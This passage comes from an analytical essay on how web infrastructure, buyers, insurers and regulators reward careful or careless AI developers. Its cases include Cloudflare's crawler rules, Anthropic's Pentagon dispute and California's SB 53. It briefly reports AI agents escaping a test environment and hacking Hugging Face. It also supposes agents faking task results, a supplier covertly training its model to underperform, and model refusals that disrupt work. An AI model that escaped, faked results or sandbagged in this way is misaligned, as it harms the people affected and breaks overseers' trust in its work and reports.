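Mixed-use crawlers therefore still face harsher treatment, but only on sites whose owners choose it. Cloudflare's previous blocks on training did not apply to these crawlers, because blocking them could remove a site from search. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites had such a block, and Rijo reports that those blocks now become the robots.txt request. For a time, Cloudflare's documentation still said that any training block would shut out mixed-use crawlers, so owners could easily have misunderstood what a setting did.

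This example shows how the change affects a company's choice between one crawler and two. Suppose a site allows search but uses robots.txt to refuse training. Its pages are worth 10 to a company's search service and another 3 to the company's models. The table shows what the company gets from the site.

| Rule | Separate crawlers | One crawler, keeps its promise | One crawler, trains anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
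| Before September 15 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| July plan | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Disallow AI Training | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Block | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Under the July plan, a company with one crawler could have gained 10 by splitting it. Under the Disallow AI Training setting, it gains nothing by splitting, and the payoffs are the same as before September. But a company that trains anyway now risks losing the label and, with it, the 10 from search. If the chance of losing the label is q, the company's expected payoff is 13(1 − q), which is more than 10 only if q is below about 0.23. So the setting can deter cheating even if Cloudflare catches it only a quarter of the time, provided Cloudflare then withdraws the label.

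There is already some reason to doubt how strictly Cloudflare applies its conditions. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reported that Google and Apple honoured training opt-outs but that Bing did not yet support the robots.txt rule. Microsoft aims to add support in early 2027. Cloudflare therefore labelled Microsoft's crawler Accountable months before it was due to honour a no-training line in robots.txt, the first of the August conditions. Site owners could, however, refuse Microsoft through tags on their pages.

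The reporting condition may have been relaxed too. Google, Apple and Microsoft had less than four weeks after Lee's announcement to produce reports that no major operator then offered. If they did not produce them in time, Cloudflare must have accepted a commitment or a weaker substitute.

### October: a shared training opt-out

On October 30, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared robots.txt signal for refusing AI training. The signal came from Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, so the effort extended beyond the companies that Cloudflare had threatened to block.

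OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary. OpenAI also promises to keep respecting its existing controls, such as a rule that names GPTBot, but does not say what it will do if a site's GPTBot rule conflicts with the site's shared preference. According to Rijo, Kelley wrote that Anthropic had "already started implementing support" but did not say when it would be live.

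An owner has to write the new group explicitly. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that an asterisk group cannot match it, so an owner who already asks every crawler to stay out has still not expressed the shared preference about training. The new line governs only how a company uses a page after fetching it, so a training crawler can comply and still visit. An owner who wants to save bandwidth also needs an ordinary crawler rule or an edge block.

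The line also has different effects at different companies. Google will treat it as a refusal of Google-Extended, which covers both training and grounding, the practice of giving a model current web pages to consult while it answers. A site that uses the line to refuse training will therefore also prevent Google's Gemini app from consulting its pages. Microsoft will offer a separate choice about grounding for each page. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Microsoft's promise that sites can refuse either use and remain eligible for Bing's search results.

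Sites can use two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to refuse AI uses of their pages, but Microsoft will stop honoring them for that purpose on March 1, 2027. Sasson warns that once Microsoft detects either new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on all of the site's pages. An owner who adds a new preference to a few pages first could unintentionally allow AI uses of the rest.

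The proposal may still become the usual way to refuse training, whatever the IETF decides. Two rival drafts are further along at the IETF, one defining the preferences and one specifying how to attach them to robots.txt, but Cooper argues that adoption by the four largest search and AI providers could decide the standard first. Many existing crawlers could also read Kelley's version sooner. The IETF group has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search but is still arguing about how to define grounding and similar uses.

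### Did the threat work?

Cloudflare may have won concessions by making a credible threat. In July it announced a date on which many sites would block three of the largest search crawlers. By that date, the three companies had accepted a shared model, and Microsoft was preparing to read a no-training rule it had not read before. By the end of October, Google and Microsoft had also backed a shared opt-out.

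The threat cannot explain everything on that list, because some of it came earlier. Google introduced a control that lets websites opt out of its AI answers four weeks before Cloudflare's July announcement, on the same day that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority imposed a binding requirement on how Google treats publishers. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* mentions talks with that regulator. The regulator scheduled the main obligations to take legal force on December 3, 2026, and gave Google until March 3, 2027 to offer the opt-out for individual pages. In February, a Google executive described such an opt-out as a major engineering project, so Google was unlikely to have built it in response to a blog post.

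The shared training opt-out has other origins too. Cooper traces the IETF's work on AI preferences partly to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise to respect machine-readable preferences. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had all been active in the IETF work. Cloudflare may have led them to agree on a signal sooner, but they already had reasons to do so.

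It is also unclear how much carrying out the threat would have hurt Google. If 17% of Cloudflare's sites block training and Cloudflare has about 20% of domains, the plan would have closed roughly 3.4% of the web's domains to Googlebot, and fewer once some owners opted out. Those sites may be more valuable than average, but each site's block would probably have hurt the site more than it hurt Google. Rijo reports that fewer than 1% of Cloudflare's sites block search crawlers. Nearly all the owners who refused training therefore wanted to stay in search, so blocking Googlebot would have harmed Cloudflare's own customers.

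Of the concessions, Microsoft's support for robots.txt best fits the first reading, because the UK order was directed at Google and Microsoft had not previously read robots.txt rules for training. Even in this case, the evidence is mostly the timing.

### Who came out ahead

On a less favourable reading, Cloudflare rewarded the wrong companies. Google, Apple and Microsoft had used one crawler for both search and training. In return for a promise, they kept the technical ability to crawl sites that refuse training. Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI run separate training crawlers, which Cloudflare blocks on the same sites. A developer might conclude that it should make its training crawler too valuable to block.

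One counterargument is that OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot and Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot can still index a site that has disallowed training, so these companies have the same permission as Google to use the pages for search but not for training. Blocking GPTBot or ClaudeBot also does no harm to a developer that would have obeyed the site's refusal anyway, because it has no reason to send a training crawler to a site whose pages it may not train on.

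I think this reply is mostly right about companies that keep their promises. The remaining unfairness is that Cloudflare enforces the refusal against OpenAI but trusts Google to comply. Google already has the page and could break its promise by training on it, while OpenAI would have to misuse its search crawler or disguise its training crawler to do the same.

The September rules also removed most of the reward for separating crawlers. A company with two crawlers has to fetch many pages twice, and the July plan would have given it an advantage in return. Now a company with one crawler can get the same access if it meets the August conditions. Those conditions don't apply to companies with separate crawlers, so these companies still have less to disclose. How much less depends on how strictly Cloudflare enforces the reporting condition.

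Cloudflare had complained about search companies' advantage. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* quotes Cloudflare's estimate that the largest search engine has access to about twice as much information as leading AI companies. If Google honours every website's refusal to allow training, the new rules should narrow that gap in training data. If it doesn't, the gap will remain, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

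### After the page leaves the site

Cloudflare can decide whether to answer a request, but once Googlebot has a page, Cloudflare cannot see whether Google puts it only in a search index or also in a training set. The URL-level reports would help an owner check that Google had recorded the refusal correctly, and they could help an honest company find its own errors. But Google would write the reports, and a company acting dishonestly could leave pages out.

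Cloudflare plans to publish examples of good and bad practice by the major operators, which puts their reputations at stake. Courts, regulators or former employees might also expose a false report. But the quick tests that revealed Perplexity's disguised crawling cannot detect whether an operator uses content for training.

Withdrawing a label is also easier when websites don't depend on the crawler. Few sites would have lost many readers when Cloudflare delisted Perplexity. If Cloudflare withdrew Googlebot's Accountable label, every site set to Disallow AI Training would start blocking Google's search crawler, and site owners would blame Cloudflare for the lost visitors. In the example above, the chance of losing the label has to exceed 0.23 to deter cheating, so even if Cloudflare detected half of all cheating, it would have to withdraw the label in nearly half of the cases it found.

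### Cloudflare's own interests

Cloudflare sells bot protection, so it benefits when website owners worry about AI crawlers and find them hard to manage alone. It also wants to handle payments between AI companies and publishers. In 2025, it opened a marketplace where sites could charge for each crawl, but it changed its approach in July 2026. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cloudflare would instead pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. Blocking training by default gives AI companies a reason to negotiate, and Cloudflare could profit from the deals.

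Cloudflare's platform also runs automated programs for thousands of other operators, so some of the traffic it sets rules for comes from its own customers. This does not show that its judgments are unfair. Its main customers are website owners, who want to keep out abusive bots and keep their place in search, and the September rules help them do both. But these owners have little interest in whether a careful developer does better than a careless one, so Cloudflare has no strong commercial reason to care either.

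### The burden on small developers

Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, so a new developer has to show that it is honest before it can reach many sites, while an established one is already verified. Lee and Becker say that Cloudflare is opening up the verification process and building tools for operators. Verification may be only a small burden for a developer with a stable crawler and a clear purpose.

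The conditions for mixed-use crawlers are more demanding. Google already runs a service that reports to site owners on their search results, and could add to it. A new search engine that wanted to use one crawl for both purposes would have to build such a service from scratch, before it had much traffic to report. It could instead run two crawlers and fetch pages twice, so the rule does not shut newcomers out. But the rule makes the single crawler, which costs less to run, mainly an option for large companies.

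When small developers run their bots on someone else's platform, a website's owner may trust the platform but not everyone who uses it, and may blame all of them for what one does. Lee and Becker propose that platforms name the operator behind each request in a header. A site could then admit one operator and refuse another, even when both use the same servers.

That solution requires operators to identify themselves, which some have good reasons not to do. Lee and Becker concede that their system may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable". They suggest exploring private rate limiting, which would let a site cap how much a visitor fetches without learning the visitor's identity. A small developer could then get access by staying under the cap, although the site still couldn't tell whether the developer trained on what it fetched.

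## Buyers who prize or penalise a developer's limits

A developer that limits how customers use its models may lose those who want the uses it forbids, though it may also attract buyers who worry about the harm an unsafe model could do them. The US military's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how large the loss of business can be.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a weapon by itself.

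The Pentagon accepted these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, when the two sides were discussing putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

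On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3.

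### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that let him exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". They define the risk differently, and different courts review decisions made under each.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same acts, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
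| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", Lin wrote. The official who wrote the Pentagon's memo had attributed the increased risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the formal determination, the same official told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that "we are very close here". Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

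The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that that law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), so a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition.

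The majority and Lin disagree about why Hegseth acted. The majority, whose reasoning is reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), said the Pentagon had hired Anthropic despite its long record of advocating AI safety, kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin noted that the limits had been in place for two years without causing distrust, and that Hegseth first threatened the "supply chain risk" label after the dispute had become public.

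If Lin is right, other developers might keep their limits safely by arguing for them in private. The D.C. Circuit's reading is that the limit itself drew the penalty. Hegseth's ultimatum supports that reading, because he demanded that Anthropic accept a term, not that it stop talking. But his February 27 announcement also attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", so the publicity may have made the penalty harsher even if it did not cause it.

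Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She read the 2018 law as covering deceptive acts of subversion and not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Neither ruling is likely to be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Writing that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.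 Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### The Pentagon's reasons

A buyer may refuse a supplier whose restrictions could interrupt essential work. Lin accepted this too, writing that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor. A military that plans an operation around a model needs that model to work throughout. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

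The Pentagon could point to some experience. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably find such a requirement unacceptable.

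Anthropic had answers to much of this. The disease agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that its limits on military use were contract terms it could not enforce technically.

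The D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a good reply, because a military that stopped updating its models would soon fall behind. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Those tests should catch most unwanted refusals, though they might miss one that appears only in rare circumstances.

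Hegseth also objected to a private company holding a veto over military operations. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but not Anthropic's executives. Someone could agree with both of Anthropic's limits and still think Congress should set them.

These arguments justify ending the contract, and perhaps keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, but not the ban in Hegseth's February announcement on contractors using Claude for unrelated business. The majority defended the narrower exclusion as a "clean break" that spared the Pentagon from investigating how each contractor used Claude. Websites refuse all crawlers to save the same kind of effort.

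The majority's reading also weakens what Stigler called marginal deterrence. Suppose a supplier objects to one military use of its model, and the label would cost it 100. If it states the objection in its contract, the Pentagon is certain to notice, and the supplier loses 100. If it says nothing and trains the model to perform badly at that task, the Pentagon might have a 30% chance of finding out, so the expected loss is 30. Because the label is the same in both cases, the honest supplier expects to lose more. The majority could answer that the law is about risk, not blame, but suppliers will respond to the losses either way. Fraud penalties could restore marginal deterrence if they applied only to the supplier that hid its restriction.

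### What Anthropic lost and its rivals gained

The $200 million agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much, so most of the loss would have come from other customers. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the repercussions of dealing with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

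Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was asking a court for protection. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, and the administration then removed the labels covered by her order, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, which, MeriTalk reports, stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts.

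That designation may still cost Anthropic business outside defence. A contractor that uses Claude for civilian customers has to keep it separate from its military work, and dropping it may be simpler. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that Blank Rome lawyers suggest contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for any technology company that sells to the military.

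Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo. Amodei runs a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence. If the layer restricts what the military can do, OpenAI kept some limits and still won the deal, perhaps because it left the final decision about lawful uses to the Pentagon.

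Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google saw a danger in the precedent and filed a brief, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic. Henderson pointed out that accepting the Pentagon's current terms doesn't protect a company if the Pentagon later asks for more.

The government also still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April 2026, the company offered agencies a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Few developers have a model that the government would seek out during a lawsuit, so a developer with weaker products would probably have suffered more for the same limits.

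### Who pays for safety in a private market

The Pentagon resented a limit because it wanted to use the model in a way the limit ruled out. A business that runs a customer-service chatbot, by contrast, has no use for a model that insults its customers or gives them false legal advice, and it suffers much of the harm when that happens.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models such a market. One provider sells access to a model, and several competing firms build products on it. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as lost reputation or fines. The game has four stages:

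1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every firm.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to pay for, which benefits only that firm.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets the prices.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety data behind its model, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost that better training could remove, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. If a and b are both 0.2 and β is 0.5, one unit of data gives a cost of 0.4 and four units give 0.3. Reaching 0.25 takes 16 units, so each improvement costs more than the last.

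Now suppose that two firms sell fairly similar products and each can spend 25 to cut its cost from 0.4 to 0.3. Leave out access fees, set the size of the market at 1,000, and set the similarity of the products at 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1. Tsoy's equations then give each firm the following profit, after paying for any training:

| | Rival does not invest | Rival invests |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | 61.0 | 53.4 |
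| Firm does not invest | 57.6 | 51.4 |

Each firm earns more by investing in safety, whatever its rival does. Lower costs let it sell more, and part of the gain comes from taking its rival's customers. But when both invest, each earns 53.4, less than the 57.6 each would earn if neither did. Tsoy therefore finds that competition generally makes firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Customers benefit because the firms produce more and charge less.

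The provider has the opposite problem. Suppose spending 25 on its safety training would raise the firms' combined profits by 40. If bargaining gives the provider half of that gain, it collects 20 in extra fees, which is less than the 25 it would spend, so it does not do the training. A careful provider can charge more for a safer model but may not recover the full value of its care.

Tsoy also assumes that the firms have the same costs, so in the example they make the same choice and no careful firm competes with a careless one. Real firms differ in how much an accident hurts them. If one of the two can leave its customers to bear the harm, perhaps because it trades under a name it can abandon, its cost is 0.3 without any training. The other firm still invests, because it earns 53.4 by doing so and 51.4 otherwise, but the market rewards its careless rival with 78.4.

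The main model has only one provider, so it can't show whether buyers would leave a careless provider for a careful one. It covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful. That assumption is reasonable for false legal advice, which no honest customer wants, but not for Anthropic's two limits, which removed something the Pentagon did want.

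### Insurers

Insurers can change who pays for an accident, and therefore how much a business gains by choosing a safer model. Some exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies, while others sell policies written for AI.

Suppose a business can choose between two chatbots. The safer one has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and the riskier one has a 5% chance, so the expected yearly losses are $10,000 and $50,000. The table compares the business's expected yearly costs if its insurer excludes AI, charges every customer the average price, or spends $5,000 testing each customer's chatbot and adds that to a price based on the result.

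| Insurer's approach | Cost with the safer chatbot | Cost with the riskier chatbot | Gain from choosing the safer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes AI losses | $10,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Charges one price | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Tests, then sets a price | $15,000 | $55,000 | $40,000 |

An exclusion treats all developers alike, but it leaves the business with the full gain from choosing a safer model. A policy with one price removes that gain and is also likely to suffer from adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the participants with the greatest hidden risks, because businesses with safer chatbots can save money by going without cover. As they leave, the price has to rise towards $50,000.

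Exclusions work less well for small companies. A business with assets of $200,000 cannot lose $1 million, so its expected losses are $2,000 with the safer chatbot and $10,000 with the other, and it gains $8,000 by choosing the safer one. The people it harms bear the rest of the losses. Insurance with tested prices would protect them better, but an insurer must tell the two chatbots apart, which is difficult when developers replace their models every few months, so that old claims involve models nobody uses any more.

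### Telling models apart

Buyers face the same difficulty, and public test results could help them. Suppose independent tests find that one AI agent cheats on 1% of its tasks, for instance by faking a result, and another cheats on 20%.

A difference this large could matter even to a buyer that cares only about money. If a business gives an agent 1,000 tasks and each instance of cheating costs $50 to find and repair, cheating at those rates would cost $500 with the first agent and $10,000 with the second. The business should therefore be willing to pay up to $9.50 more per task for the first. The difference could be smaller in practice, because test scenarios may give agents more opportunities to cheat than ordinary work does.

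In Leland's market, good sellers left because buyers paid everyone the average price. Public test results let buyers pay more for the better product without a regulator excluding anyone. But developers may then train their models to do well on the published measures and neglect others.

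## Regulators who do or do not distinguish

Regulators have more ways than other gatekeepers to favour careful developers. They can fine a developer, spare it paperwork, or make it pay for harm, whereas a customer that dislikes how a developer behaves can only stop buying from it. A rule favours careful developers if it reduces the burden of being careful or increases the penalty for being careless. The European Union has deliberately tried to write rules that do this. Other rules apply regardless of conduct, and California's main AI safety law can penalise a developer for promising more than its rivals.

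### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on every company that provides a general-purpose model in Europe. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

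The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and its safety and security chapter is for the few with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) offered signatories "streamlined compliance" and more predictable enforcement, because the Commission would concentrate on whether they kept to the Code. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must prove another way that it meets them, which the Commission expects to involve more administrative work.

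Signing may also affect fines. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real GPAI Deadline*, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. Even a 10% reduction could save that developer up to €60 million. But the Article does not specify a reduction, and the Commission could conceivably hold a broken commitment against the signatory.

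Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among the first 26 signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

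An example shows when signing the Code would distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Suppose that signing saves a developer 3 in paperwork. A developer that already does most of what the Code asks would spend 1 on the rest, so it would gain 2 by signing. One that does very little would have to spend 8, so it would lose 5 by signing and would not sign. But if the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, never checked, the second developer could sign, change nothing and gain 3.

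Even with good checks, the Code rewards developers for signing, which is not quite the same as being careful. If Kaplan is right that the Code goes beyond the Act, a developer that meets every legal duty but declines the extra measures could still face more paperwork than a signatory. The Commission can answer that it has to assess a non-signatory's evidence from scratch, which takes work on both sides.

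The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026, so it is too early to tell whether signatories get easier treatment in practice. For models already on the market when the duties began, the rules become enforceable only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office has opened complaint channels for the public, whistleblowers, and companies that build on other companies' models. These should make it harder to sign the Code and then ignore it, since employees and business customers can see things that a published policy does not show.

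### Safe harbours in US states

A safe harbour reduces or removes liability for companies that meet stated conditions. Texas has one in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law forbids a short list of uses, such as building a system intended to encourage self-harm or unlawful discrimination. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, or if it discovers one through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

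This gives companies a reason to look for problems, because finding one first can protect them. But the reward is small, because most of the prohibitions depend on intent. A careful developer seldom intends to encourage self-harm, so it will rarely need the defence.

OpenAI wanted a much broader arrangement in California. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer read this as a request for a free pass. A kinder reading is that proving the same thing twice doesn't make a company safer, but that holds only if the other rules are at least as strict as California's.

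California accepted a narrow version of the idea. Under the law it passed that September, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are as strict as California's, or nearly so. A developer can then choose to follow those rules instead of the state's, but breaks state law if it chooses them and fails to comply. This saves developers duplicate work on incident reports but gives them no credit for other precautions.

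### Binding developers to their own promises

That California law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which has been in force since the start of 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.

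The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The law does not prescribe standards or methods for these topics, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. The developer decides what the framework says and is then legally bound to follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

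Critics can therefore argue that the law penalises ambitious promises. Suppose two developers each give outside testers ten days with a new model. The first had promised thirty days, and the second had promised "appropriate access". Only the first has broken the law, although both did the same thing, so a lawyer would advise either company to use the second wording.

OpenAI may already have run into this problem. In a framework published in May 2026, it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, complained that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said the watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, adding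 that companies then have to follow them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older framework, which Midas says does not assess loss of control.

SB 53 makes such tiers optional, asking for thresholds "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". If OpenAI had described its thresholds in looser terms, Midas would have had much less to complain about. The four categories match risks that the Commission lists for the most advanced models under the AI Act, so OpenAI may have written the document with both sets of rules in mind. If so, the detail that was useful under the AI Act also left the company open to a complaint under SB 53.

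Several features of SB 53 make vagueness less attractive than this suggests. A developer cannot skip a topic, because a framework must cover all ten to comply. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a new model, so outsiders can see how little a vague framework produced. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which lets regulators, customers and journalists ask why the developer dropped a promise.

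These requirements narrow the loophole but don't close it. The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and a few cautious sentences might be enough. The deadline for justifying a change also runs from the change, so a developer can withdraw a burdensome promise first and explain afterwards. This makes ambitious promises less risky for developers, but also less valuable to anyone relying on them.

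The law's good-faith exception covers false or misleading statements that the developer made honestly and reasonably. It would not protect the developer that promised thirty days, because failing to follow the framework is a separate violation with no such exception. A court could still treat an honest lapse as less severe and set a lower penalty.

Most developers can easily afford the penalties. For the smallest company with a duty to publish a framework, the maximum of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier draft allowed $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A careful developer probably has more to fear from the publicity of a lawsuit than from the fine, and a careless one may not fear the law much. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) also criticizes SB 53 for having no systematic way to check compliance. The attorney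 general therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and his own suspicions, and specific promises are the easiest to check.

SB 53 does help careful developers in one respect. Every large frontier developer now has to publish a framework, so a company can no longer avoid criticism by staying silent. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that deal with safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how much detail a framework needs among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law. Requiring more detail from every developer would reduce what any of them could gain by promising little.

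### Reporting near misses

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, as does harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

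In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, thinks California should have kept his stricter earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed.

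When the threshold for mandatory reporting is high, each developer decides whether to disclose its near misses. A developer that publishes them gives critics and prosecutors material to use against it, while a rival with just as many can stay silent. When a report is compulsory, however, SB 53 protects the company by keeping the report out of public records. The state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. Anonymity should make developers more willing to report fully, but it also prevents customers from learning which companies have fewer incidents.

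### Paying for harm afterwards

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face.

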